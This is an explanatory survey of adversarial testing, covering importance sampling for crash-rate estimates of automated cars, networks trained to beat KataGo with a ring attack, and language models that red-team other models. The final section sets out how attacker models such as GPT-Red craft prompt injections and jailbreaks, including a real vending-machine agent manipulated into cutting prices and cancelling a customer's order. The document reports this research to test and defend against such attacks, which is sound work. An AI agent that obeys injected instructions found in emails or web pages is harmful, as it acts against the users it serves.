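To find out how often a system fails, a tester can still use an adversary, provided that each failure counts for less when the adversary made it more common. This is importance sampling. Let P(x) be the probability that ordinary traffic produces the run *x*, and let f(x) be 1 if the car fails in that run and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate is

Σ P(x) · f(x), over all possible runs.

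Let q(x) be the probability that the adversary's test produces the same run. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing, so the failure rate also equals

Σ q(x) · [P(x) / q(x)] · f(x).

To calculate this average, the tester counts each failure in the adversary's test as W = P(x)/q(x) instead of 1, adds up these weights, and divides by the total number of runs.

Suppose another car cuts in during 0.1% of ordinary runs, and the adversary raises this to 50% of 1,000 test runs. The car under test fails in 150 of the 500 runs with a cut-in and in none of the others. Each failure gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated failure rate is 150 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0003, or 0.03%. A direct calculation gives the same rate, because the car fails in 30% of cut-ins and 30% of 0.1% is 0.03%. If the car really never fails without a cut-in, ordinary simulation would need about 590,000 runs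 to estimate the rate as precisely.

But the estimate depends on that "if". A failure in one of the other 500 runs would have a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2, and would raise the estimate from 0.03% to 0.23%. Seeing no failures in those 500 runs only suggests that the failure rate without a cut-in is below about 0.6%. The test therefore measures cut-in failures much more precisely than other failures. An adversary has to make the right failures more common, and the tester may not know in advance which those are.

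In a run with many steps, the weight is the product of P/q over all of them. Small differences between P and q build up quickly. A ratio of 0.95 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of 0.006, while a ratio of 1.05 gives 131. A few heavily weighted runs could then dominate the estimate. Leaving ordinary behaviour unchanged at most steps helps, because the ratio at those steps is exactly 1.

### Training traffic to challenge an automated car

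Average US drivers crash about 1.9 times per million miles, so an automated car would need hundreds of millions of miles of ordinary driving to show that it is as safe. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) use "curse of rarity" to describe how the rarity of such events hampers both training and testing. It also affects adversaries, because a network learning to cause crashes has hardly any crashes to learn from.

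Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, dealt with this by training only on critical moments, when the surrounding vehicles' actions could change the chance of a crash. Most moments are not critical, but ordinary reinforcement learning uses them all to adjust the network, and the noise from the uncritical ones hides the few that matter. The team deleted the uncritical moments from the training data and joined up the rest. In one simulated crash, a car cut in and forced the automated car to brake, and 2.8 seconds later a car behind changed lanes and a crash followed. The 28 time steps in between were uncritical, so training treated the two manoeuvres as consecutive.

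To test the idea, the team trained a network to control the eight nearest vehicles, with a reward of 20 for each crash and 0 otherwise. Deleting uncritical moments removed 80.5% of the runs entirely and 99.3% of all time steps. The network learned to cause more crashes when it trained on the remaining data. The same algorithm made no progress when it trained on all the data.

Estimating a crash rate requires an adversary that interferes less. The surrounding vehicles drive as people do in recorded traffic except at critical moments, when the network sets the probability that the most threatening vehicle makes a dangerous manoeuvre. The network's reward is zero for a run without a crash and negative for a run with one, and the penalty is larger for crashes with larger weights. A large weight means that the crash is too rare in the test compared with ordinary traffic, so training leads the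 network to produce the most likely crashes more often.

The table shows how many tests were needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%.

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
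| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on the Mcity urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the two-lane highway, the simulated car crashed in 0.32% of runs with trained traffic and in 0.000016% of runs with ordinary traffic, about 20,000 times less often. The speed-up is less than 20,000-fold because crashes with unequal weights carry less information. These figures imply that ordinary traffic needed about 30 crashes to reach the required precision, while trained traffic needed about 290. After weighting, the crash rate, mix of crash types and impact speeds matched those from ordinary traffic. The team could check this because they had also run 234 million simulations with ordinary traffic. The counts exclude training, which used 500 processor cores.

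On the tracks, a real Lincoln drove among virtual vehicles, whose positions it received by radio. The figures for ordinary testing are calculated, because nobody drove the 25 million laps needed to measure them. The team also used a simpler model of human driving for these tests, because even 10,000 laps would have been too many for a university group. The track results show that the method can work with a real car, but they are weak evidence of how often that car would crash on a public road.

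### Failures that the adversary never produces

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average only if q(x) is above zero for every failure that ordinary traffic could produce. If the adversary never produces some kind of failure, failures of that kind add nothing to the estimate, regardless of the weights.

This is a real danger in the car experiments because the highest possible reward is zero, so a network can do well by avoiding crashes that would carry heavy weights. Feng and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a network on runs it had generated itself. The network caused more and more crashes during training, yet the finished test underestimated the crash rate. They solved the problem by collecting all the training data with a fixed rule that made a dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time at critical moments, whatever the network had learned.

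They noticed the underestimate because they knew the true rate from ordinary simulation. For a very safe car, that comparison would take too many runs. The weights of all the runs, including those without a failure, should average 1, which is quick to check. In the cut-in example they do, since 500 × 0.002 + 500 × 1.998 = 1,000. But if the adversary leaves out failures that make up 0.1% of ordinary runs, the average only falls to about 0.999, and chance variation over 1,000 runs would hide the difference. The missing failures would still be more than three times as common as the cut-in failures (0.1% against 0.03%).

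Testing can't find failures whose causes are missing from the simulation. In 2023, the team varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, but not the weather or the condition of road signs, so failing in fog would not affect a car's score. The ACAS X tests had a similar limit because simulated pilots could not ignore an instruction and simulated sensors could not misread an altitude.

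### Getting ordinary traffic right

The weights also depend on P(x), which comes from a model of human behaviour. If cut-ins happen in 0.2% of ordinary runs rather than 0.1%, each failure in the example should weigh 0.004, and the correct estimate is 0.06%. More test runs would make the wrong estimate more precise without revealing the mistake.

Crashes are so rare in recorded driving that a model trained on recordings can easily get their frequency wrong. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore builds human error into the model. Each simulated driver has a small chance of briefly overlooking one of the six nearest road users. The researchers run the simulation, compare the mix of crashes with official records, adjust the probability of each type of error, and repeat.

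The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), reports that simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the team had adjusted the model to match crash statistics. The comparison also covers only people driving among other people. Drivers may behave differently around an automated car, especially one that brakes unexpectedly.

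The team then tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulation of the Mcity test site. It crashed about 3 times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers. The team also tested it on 14 basic skills in preset situations, many deliberately difficult, and it passed 6. When a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, the system crashed in 79% of the test runs. The simulated traffic also exposed a fault nobody had listed beforehand, in which the car stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts. The developers fixed the fault after the team reported it.

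Measuring a crash rate this high hardly requires an adversary. About 30 crashes are enough to estimate the rate to within 30%, and Autoware.Universe would have that many in 10,000 miles of ordinary simulation. A car as safe as a human driver would take about 10 million miles to have as many. The method is most useful for cars that rarely crash, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Autoware may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's.

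The 2023 track tests at Mcity used an older version of Autoware. The 21 million ordinary tests in the table imply only about 1.4 crashes per million tests, compared with 3 per thousand miles in 2026. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the software, routes and units all differ. Still, the newer software is unlikely to be thousands of times worse, and the simplified traffic of 2023 probably explains much of the gap. An unbiased estimate can still be far from the true crash rate, because "unbiased" means only that it agrees on average with ordinary simulation using the same traffic model.

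### From the simulator to the road

Even with perfectly realistic traffic, a test can mislead if the simulated car doesn't behave like the real one. A review, *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), distinguishes two kinds of error. If the simulator is easier than the road, real failures never appear and engineers become falsely confident. Faults in the simulator can also cause false alarms, so engineers waste time on crashes that couldn't happen. An adversary probably makes false alarms more common, because it searches for anything that causes a failure and a simulator flaw may be the easiest to find, much as a search for misclassified digits may find it easiest to turn a 3 into a real 8.

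Engineers at several companies interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) said that how realistic a simulator must be depends on its purpose. A simulator good enough to test how a car plans its route through traffic may be useless for testing whether its cameras recognise a pedestrian in low sun. Shadows, reflections and sensor behaviour are hard to imitate. Newer techniques that rebuild scenes from real images narrow the gap between simulation and reality but haven't closed it.

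One way to measure the gap between simulation and reality is to repeat the same test under simulated, mixed and real conditions. Lambertenghi (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a small-scale vehicle with a real camera and laser scanner to test two driving systems in pure simulation, in two mixtures of real and virtual testing, and in fully real tests with physical obstacles. Some failures appeared in one kind of test but not another. The study traces these differences to how the vehicle responds to commands, what its sensors perceive and how it behaves as a result. Tests on a small indoor vehicle can't establish how large the gap is for a full-sized car on a public road, but replaying a sample of simulated failures on a track would be a sensible check for any test of this kind.

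### Newer scenario generators

Much of the work in 2025 and 2026 aims to make dangerous scenes more realistic and varied. *PCASim* (2026) criticises older adversarial methods for being slow and producing scenes with little variety. It also describes attempts to improve on them, including a GAN combined with reinforcement learning and human driving data, and language models that write and revise scenarios.

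Two projects use records of real crashes. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) compares its generator with a standard traffic predictor over 1,000 simulated runs each. The standard predictor keeps only the six most likely patterns from its training data, so it produces rare and dangerous behaviour too seldom. The new generator caused crashes more often, with varied positions at impact. CrashSim, from *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), finds real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated road users, which should make crashes develop the way real ones do. Both methods depend on what the crash records contain, which is mostly the behaviour of human drivers.

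*SaFeR* (2026) addresses scenarios in which another driver swerves across the road at the last moment. It estimates which situations still leave the car a way to escape and keeps the scenario within them, so that the car could have avoided every crash. This rule is good for finding faults in how a car reacts, but less suitable for estimating a crash rate, because unavoidable crashes also happen on real roads. A car can also put itself in a situation it cannot escape, for example by lingering in another driver's blind spot, and a test that excludes such situations might not penalise that.

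Generated scenarios can also serve as training data. University of Michigan Engineering (2026) reports that adding simulated near misses to the crashes used in training improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90% in tests at Mcity. A car trained on an adversary's scenarios needs a new test, preferably with a different adversary, because it may have learned to handle mostly the kinds of scenarios the first one generates.

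## Go programs beaten by a network trained against them

KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any human, but since 2022 researchers have repeatedly beaten it with networks that play Go badly. Its developers repaired the weakness more than once, and each time a newly trained adversary exploited a variant of it.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of stones by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. The Go program KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search looks ahead before each move. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat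 Superhuman Go AIs* that, without search, the strongest KataGo version of mid-2022 played at the level of a weak professional, and that it was superhuman above 128 visits.

Researchers attacked the Go program KataGo with an adversarial policy, a way of playing that a network learns in order to make one particular opponent play badly. The adversary can only place stones or pass, like any player, so every game is a valid test, and the rules of Go determine whether KataGo failed.

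### How the adversary learned

The team trained a much smaller network, starting from random weights, on games against a fixed version of KataGo. The network learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

The adversary also used Monte Carlo tree search, the method from the aircraft tests, with its own network suggesting which moves to explore. When an ordinary Go program searches, it picks its opponent's moves the same way it picks its own. The adversary's search instead queried KataGo's network on KataGo's turns and drew a move from the probabilities it returned. This is a form of gray-box access, because the adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its weights.

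A random network would lose every game against the full KataGo, so training began against an early, weak version that used no search. When the adversary won at least half its games (later three quarters), training moved on to a stronger version. Once it reached the strongest version, that version was given more and more search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

Training the adversary took the equivalent of about 2,223 days on a single V100 graphics processor, 14% of the team's estimate for KataGo's own training. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of that estimate, already won 94% of games at 4,096 visits.

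### A dispute over the rules

The team's first adversary instead won by getting KataGo to pass too early, then passing as well to end the game. Under the computer rules in use, the adversary's stray stones inside KataGo's territory prevented that territory from counting. Human players would normally agree that such stones were dead and remove them. The adversary needed only 0.13% of KataGo's training compute and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search.

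One reader of *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, an online post about this result, objected that KataGo would have won under human rules, but later called the matter less clear-cut. Wang and colleagues reply that they had configured KataGo for the computer rules, which were among the rules it had trained on. The failure is therefore valid, though not very interesting to people who play by human rules.

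The team then blocked KataGo from passing while it still had useful moves to make. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. The team trained a new adversary against it, which led to the much more serious attack described next. That attack also worked with the block removed.

### The ring of stones

The new adversary won all 1,000 games against the original KataGo playing without search, and 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. When KataGo used 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end home hardware, the adversary won 72% of 50 games.

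The adversary starts by placing a small group of stones that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and eventually captures it. In one game that the team analysed, as late as move 189, KataGo could still have saved its ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the capture.

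David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network counts liberties by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information could circle back, so the network would count the same liberties again and judge the group much safer than it is. This remains a hypothesis, but rings are rare in normal play, so self-play would have done little to correct the error.

More search helps KataGo, but not enough to fix the weakness. The team took five positions from lost games in which KataGo could still have won and gave it a billion visits to find the right move. It chose a losing move in all five.

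### Weak at Go, strong against KataGo

A Go novice on the team beat the adversary. The adversary also played more than 2,300 games on a public server, where it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. Yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. The adversary must be exploiting a particular weakness in KataGo, because a network that was simply better at Go wouldn't lose to beginners.

People can exploit this weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked bot on the same server, a version of KataGo run by someone else. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would beat almost anyone. Other players have since used ring attacks against the Go programs ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai.

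The adversary itself transferred less well, winning 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Its search was still predicting KataGo's moves instead of its opponents' moves, which must have reduced its wins. Even these few wins are notable, because the best human players almost never beat these programs.

### Three defences

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 400 games against the new version at 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against repaired versions, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

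*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence on later versions and added two others. One was repeated adversarial training. In each of nine rounds, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. A transformer might avoid the ring mistake if the convolutional design caused it.

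The table shows how often newly trained ring-attack adversaries won. The last column gives the compute used to train each adversary, including any earlier adversary it was built on, as a share of the compute used to train its target. The original attack's share is 10% here because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute.

| Target | Moderate search | Heavy search | Compute |
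|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, same defence with more positions | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Vision transformer | not reported | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

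The defences made KataGo harder to beat when it used a lot of search, but none came close to removing the weakness. The nine rounds also made it somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The undefended KataGo won 66% of games against the version that went through them when both used 4,096 visits.

The December 2023 version also had a weakness unrelated to rings. One adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give up two stones for nothing. KataGo then couldn't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The adversary's win rate fell quickly as KataGo searched more.

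The transformer's 467% is misleading because it compares the adversary's total training, including the whole original attack, with that of a target that had little training. The additional training took 409 processor-days, compared with 563 for the target. The transformer played at about the level of top human professionals and made the same mistake. In one position on a small board, Black was winning, but the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning at 512 visits. When the team swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate dropped to 1.7%.

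This rules out the convolutional design as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to unlearn a mistake they share. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested networks that combine convolutional and transformer designs against the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues describe such hybrids as more robust than a similar convolutional network but still vulnerable.

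### Retesting a repaired model

The May 2024 version shows that reusing an old adversary can make a repair look more successful than it is. KataGo's developers had added positions from the two latest attacks to its training. At 4,096 visits, the ring adversary that had won 65% of games against the December version won 3%. The two-stone adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits. But the new ring adversary in the table won 75% of games at 4,096 visits after only 293 processor-days of further training, less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo.

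The earlier adversaries' losses show that KataGo had learned to handle those particular attacks, but not that it had learned to judge rings. To a person, the variants look like the same trick with a ring of a different size or shape, and anyone who can stop one can probably stop them all. KataGo's repairs didn't generalise across the variants like this, so a repaired model needs to be tested with an adversary trained against the repaired version.

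A single new adversary may miss a weakness. Tseng and colleagues trained another one against the nine-round KataGo, starting from an early network that hadn't learned the ring attack. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. That result alone would have made KataGo look nearly safe with more search, but the adversary from the ninth round won 59% at the same setting. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight had also done poorly against their targets. The final adversary later beat those targets, so the earlier adversaries' training had probably stalled.

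Training progress is also hard to predict. The original adversary improved little for a few hundred processor-days, then suddenly began to beat KataGo running with heavy search. A tester with a smaller budget would have stopped before this and reported that KataGo was robust.

Old adversaries are worth keeping because a new one can lose the ability to exploit an old weakness. The original adversary's win rate against the unrepaired KataGo fell from 97.3% to 55.8% after extra training against the 2023 repairs. Testing with only the new adversary could therefore miss a repair that has stopped working.

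### How much one game can show

Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues argue that robustness should be easy to achieve in Go, because the programs are far better than people, the attacker has few legal moves, and playing well doesn't conflict with resisting attack. Both could be true. The experiments show that a program can play at a superhuman level on average and still make a mistake that a beginner would avoid, but they can't show how common this is in other systems.

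The adversary also played about a million training games against an opponent that never changed, and it could query that opponent's network at will. Someone attacking a program on a remote server would usually have much less access, and a program that learned from its losses might adapt before the attack worked. But this access was needed only to discover the trick. Pelrine used the trick against a stranger's bot without any access beyond playing the games. Developers testing their own model have at least as much access as the adversary did.

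In several tests, some adversaries searched more than their targets, using 600 visits against 512. To check whether this explained their wins, Tseng and colleagues cut the adversaries' search. Three of them still won 55% to 91% of games with 64 visits, and 13% to 29% with no search.

As with the aircraft search, these win rates don't measure how often the target fails in ordinary use. Players had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them.

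A lasting repair may also be possible. Defending against any one known attack took little computing. Over the nine rounds, training the defender took 282 processor-days, while training the attackers took 5,114. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest that if varied attacks could be produced faster, training against them could eventually cover the whole weakness. They didn't attack the larger KataGo networks that appeared from May 2024.

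### Evidence from other games

Later results differ on whether programs become harder to exploit as they improve. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, a program that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker through self-play. The researchers froze Solly at different stages of training and trained new opponents against each version. In a small three-player form of the game, Solly became harder for these opponents to exploit as its training went on. The Go transformer, by contrast, became more vulnerable to the ring attack as it grew stronger. A small game has fewer situations in which a weakness could go undetected, which may explain part of the difference.

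*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of test to compare training methods. It freezes a trained player, trains a new opponent against it until the opponent stops improving, and reports the opponent's success rate. Almost all the selected players trained with two-player methods were harder to exploit than a player trained alone. Self-play and similar methods may therefore give some protection, even if they left KataGo with a large weakness.

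*When Actions Disappear* (2026) reports that self-play programs in poker and several other games are brittle against an attacker that can remove some of their available moves. Further training didn't restore their performance. An ordinary opponent can't do this, so the result is weaker evidence about normal play than the KataGo games are.

Training an adversary takes a lot of computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a method that uses less computation to search for situations in which a trained player does badly, without training a network or using gradients. But those situations may never come up in a real game. Wang and colleagues built a Go position by hand that Black can win with a simple strategy, and KataGo lost it as Black 40% of the time when playing itself. That position looks nothing like one from a real game, whereas the ring adversary had to reach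 every winning position through legal moves against KataGo's own replies.

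## Language models tested by attacker models

Red teaming is developers' term for deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour from a model. When one language model red-teams another, a third model usually has to judge the replies, because there is no rule for deciding whether a reply is offensive or dangerous, as there is for deciding who lost a game of Go. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of this kind. One model wrote questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier judged the answers.

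### Four ways to write the questions

The chatbot and the question writer both ran on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The judge was a much smaller version of Gopher, trained on conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots. It gave each reply a probability *r* of being offensive. The question writer needed only replies from the chatbot.

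Perez and colleagues compared four ways of producing questions. In the simplest, Gopher continued a numbered list of questions to ask someone. This produced 500,000 different questions, and the judge flagged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%).

For few-shot generation, the team put five of those questions into the instructions as examples. The chance of choosing a question was proportional to e^(10r), where r was its reply's score, so a question whose reply scored 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one whose reply scored 0.1. For supervised learning, they trained Gopher further on the questions that had drawn offensive replies. Both methods drew offensive replies more often and at similar rates. Few-shot generation kept the questions about as varied as before, while supervised learning made them more alike.

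Reinforcement learning had the highest success rate. The reward was −log(1 − *r*), where *r* was the judge's estimated probability that the reply was offensive. The reward is 0.7 when *r* is 0.5 and 4.6 when *r* is 0.99, so training strongly favoured replies that scored close to 1. To keep the questions varied, the team penalised the attacker model for straying from its starting behaviour. With the weakest penalty, more than 40% of questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of all the questions contained the word "invisible" because the model kept rewording one idea that worked.

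With the strongest penalty, the questions were about as difficult and varied as those written by paid human testers. People more often used offensive questions to get offensive replies. Offensive questions made up 36% of theirs, compared with at most 19% of those from reinforcement learning and 2.3% of those from the simple list. People and models therefore probably find different failures, and the team sees the two approaches as complementary.

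### Why trained attackers repeat themselves

Newer attackers have the same problem. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker against a smaller defender, which was also learning. The attacker wrote 16 attacks for each harmful request in a training set, and a judge marked each attack 1 if it worked and 0 if it didn't. The training signal for an attack was

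A = (r − r̄) / σ,

where *r* is its mark, and r̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the 16 marks. If 4 of the 16 work, each success gets about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes attacks with positive values more likely. A near-copy of an old success earns as much as a success of a completely new kind, so nothing in the signal encourages variety.

Tava measured variety by using a network to turn each attack into a list of numbers, then averaging the distances between attacks written for the same request. In one run, this average fell 40%, from 0.228 to 0.137. In final checks, all three runs had lost between 37% and 39% of their original variety. The share of requests on which the first attack worked had risen from at most 4% to between 58% and 81%. Attacks that presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical grew from 14% of successes early in training to 63% at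 the end.

Some of the loss may come from the measure, because the attacks became longer during training and longer attacks tend to score as more alike. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the loss was 28% to 32%.

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) tested whether a defender that learns to block old attacks forces the attacker to find new ones. It compared one run in which the defender was frozen with another in which it was updated. After 12 rounds of attacker training, the attacker had kept 50% of its variety against the frozen defender and 89% against the updated one. After 24 rounds, the figures were 52% and 55%. Updating the defender seems to delay the loss of variety without preventing it. However, there was only one run of each kind, and the two already differed before the first defender update, so chance may explain part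 of the early gap.

Tava thinks the success-only reward is the most likely cause. Attacks that resembled an earlier success worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than others, so an attacker rewarded only for success will gradually produce more of them.

An obvious remedy is to reward variety directly, for example with

reward = success + λ · novelty,

where novelty is 1 minus the attack's similarity to the closest earlier attack. If λ is 0.5, a successful near-copy with similarity 0.9 earns 1.05, while a successful attack with similarity 0.3 earns 1.35. A failed attack with similarity 0.3 still earns 0.35, so if λ is too large the attacker can do well by writing novel nonsense.

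Some researchers add a novelty reward for attacks that differ from past attempts. *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026) instead replaces ordinary reinforcement learning with GFlowNets, which learn to produce outputs with probability proportional to their rewards. An attack with a reward of 3 should appear three times as often as one with a reward of 1, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning tends to drop the weaker attack.

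Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, required the final set of attacks from their search to reach a minimum level of diversity and expose failures in a minimum share of six categories. The search found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities in the open model GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 12 found by human experts using the same number of queries.

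### How GPT-Red learns to attack

In July 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-Red, an attacker model trained with roughly as much computing as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of its main GPT-5 models. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) call this the largest safety training run ever documented. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time.

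GPT-Red mainly looks for prompt injections, pieces of text that make a model follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. An indirect injection is in material that an AI agent reads while working for a user, such as an email or a web page. A direct injection is in the chat and is meant to override the developer's rules. GPT-Red also trained on jailbreaks, which are meant to get a model to produce content it should refuse.

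Each round of training for indirect injections works like this:

1. The system picks a task, a defender model to carry it out, a place where outside text enters the task, and a goal for the attacker, such as leaking simulated private data.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises. Only the version it finally submits counts.
3. Programs and language models check that the attack keeps to the rules. GPT-Red may control the text of a web page, for example, but not the search tool that returned it. An invalid attack earns a reward of zero.
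4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the original task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The defender must finish the task as well as resist attacks. If its reward depended only on resisting attacks, the defender could do well by ignoring every email and web page.

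GPT-Red has access to the user's latest message and the text it is about to replace, but not to the defender's weights. It can also query the defender a limited number of times, and sometimes has access to the probabilities the defender assigned to its words. In a test with an attacker that had no special training, revising one attack over many queries worked better than using the same number of queries on separate attempts.

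### Many defenders instead of one

In early experiments, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against a single defender, and the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. This fits Tava's finding that one changing defender isn't enough. Wallace's team then used a population of defenders that resisted different kinds of attack, so that no single kind would beat them all.

To check whether this worked, they trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then took the attacks that had beaten one defender and tried them on the other eight. These attacks often failed, which suggests that the attacker had learned to target each model's own weaknesses. For GPT-Red, the team bases its claim of strong diversity on reading the attacks, not on a measurement like Tava's.

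Training against a changing defender also seems to have preserved the attacker's old skills. In a smaller experiment, later versions of the attacker beat nearly every version of the defender more often than earlier attackers did. By contrast, the adversary that beat KataGo became worse at exploiting the original program after more training against repaired versions.

### GPT-Red against human testers

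In late 2025, people competed to plant instructions that would mislead AI agents. OpenAI rebuilt the competition's scenarios, which differed from those its attacker model, GPT-Red, had trained on, and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in them. The company's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human testers in 13%.

Part of this lead comes from practising on the defender. GPT-5.5, with instructions but no special training, did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack. It did much better when it could try attacks on the defender first, though still not as well as GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues add that the result doesn't show that GPT-Red is better than people in general, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it wouldn't produce. A comparison on fixed scenarios gives people little chance to do so.

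GPT-Red also worked in settings unlike those it was trained in. It attacked a coding agent in ten new scenarios, trying to steal data. GPT-5.5 without GPT-Red's training matched it on the easy scenarios but stalled on the harder ones, where GPT-Red kept making progress. In another test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation first, then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

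### What the attacks did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. How robust the new model looks depends heavily on the test:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red in the competition scenarios | under 4% |
| Text that imitates the model's own reasoning | 4.1% |
| Strong attacks and kinds of task held back from training | 11% to just under 50% |
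| Attacks written by people in the competition | 0% |

The improvement is large. Attacks that imitate a model's private reasoning, so that the model treats the attacker's plan as its own, worked 94.8% of the time on GPT-5.1. OpenAI also reports that the training did not affect the model's ordinary capabilities, so GPT-5.6 didn't become safer just by doing less.

The results on held-back material are less impressive but are probably a better guide to how the model handles unfamiliar attacks. For one test, the team sorted GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. For others, the team held back whole data sets and one type of work, coding with tools. Some of the remaining failures may be marking errors, which the team says affect all of these tests.

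GPT-Red could adapt its attacks to GPT-5.6 by querying it, but had been trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. As with KataGo, a fairer test would use an attacker trained against the repaired model.

Wallace and colleagues say that robustness "remains far from solved". GPT-Red has had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks than on other attacks, so its failure to break a model in those areas is weaker evidence of safety. But the competition-style tests left out the extra safeguards around a deployed model, so real attackers should succeed less often than attackers did in those tests.

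### Attacking goals not seen in training

A tester may want to check for a kind of failure that no existing attacker model has trained on. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker built at NVIDIA for this purpose. The tester describes a goal in plain language, such as getting the target to write malicious software. A large language model turns the description into specific examples, ways to disguise the request, and a checklist for judging the target's replies. A small model, Qwen3-8B, then learns to write attacks from the examples and disguises. It receives a reward of 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one and −0.2 for badly formatted output.

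The attacker's success rate rose from 33.89% to 85% on the kinds of goal used in training, but only from 20.87% to 29.35% on new kinds. Another version of the attacker reached 37.8% on the new kinds. For some of the new goals, success peaked early in training and then fell, which suggests that the attacker was specialising in the goals it was trained on.

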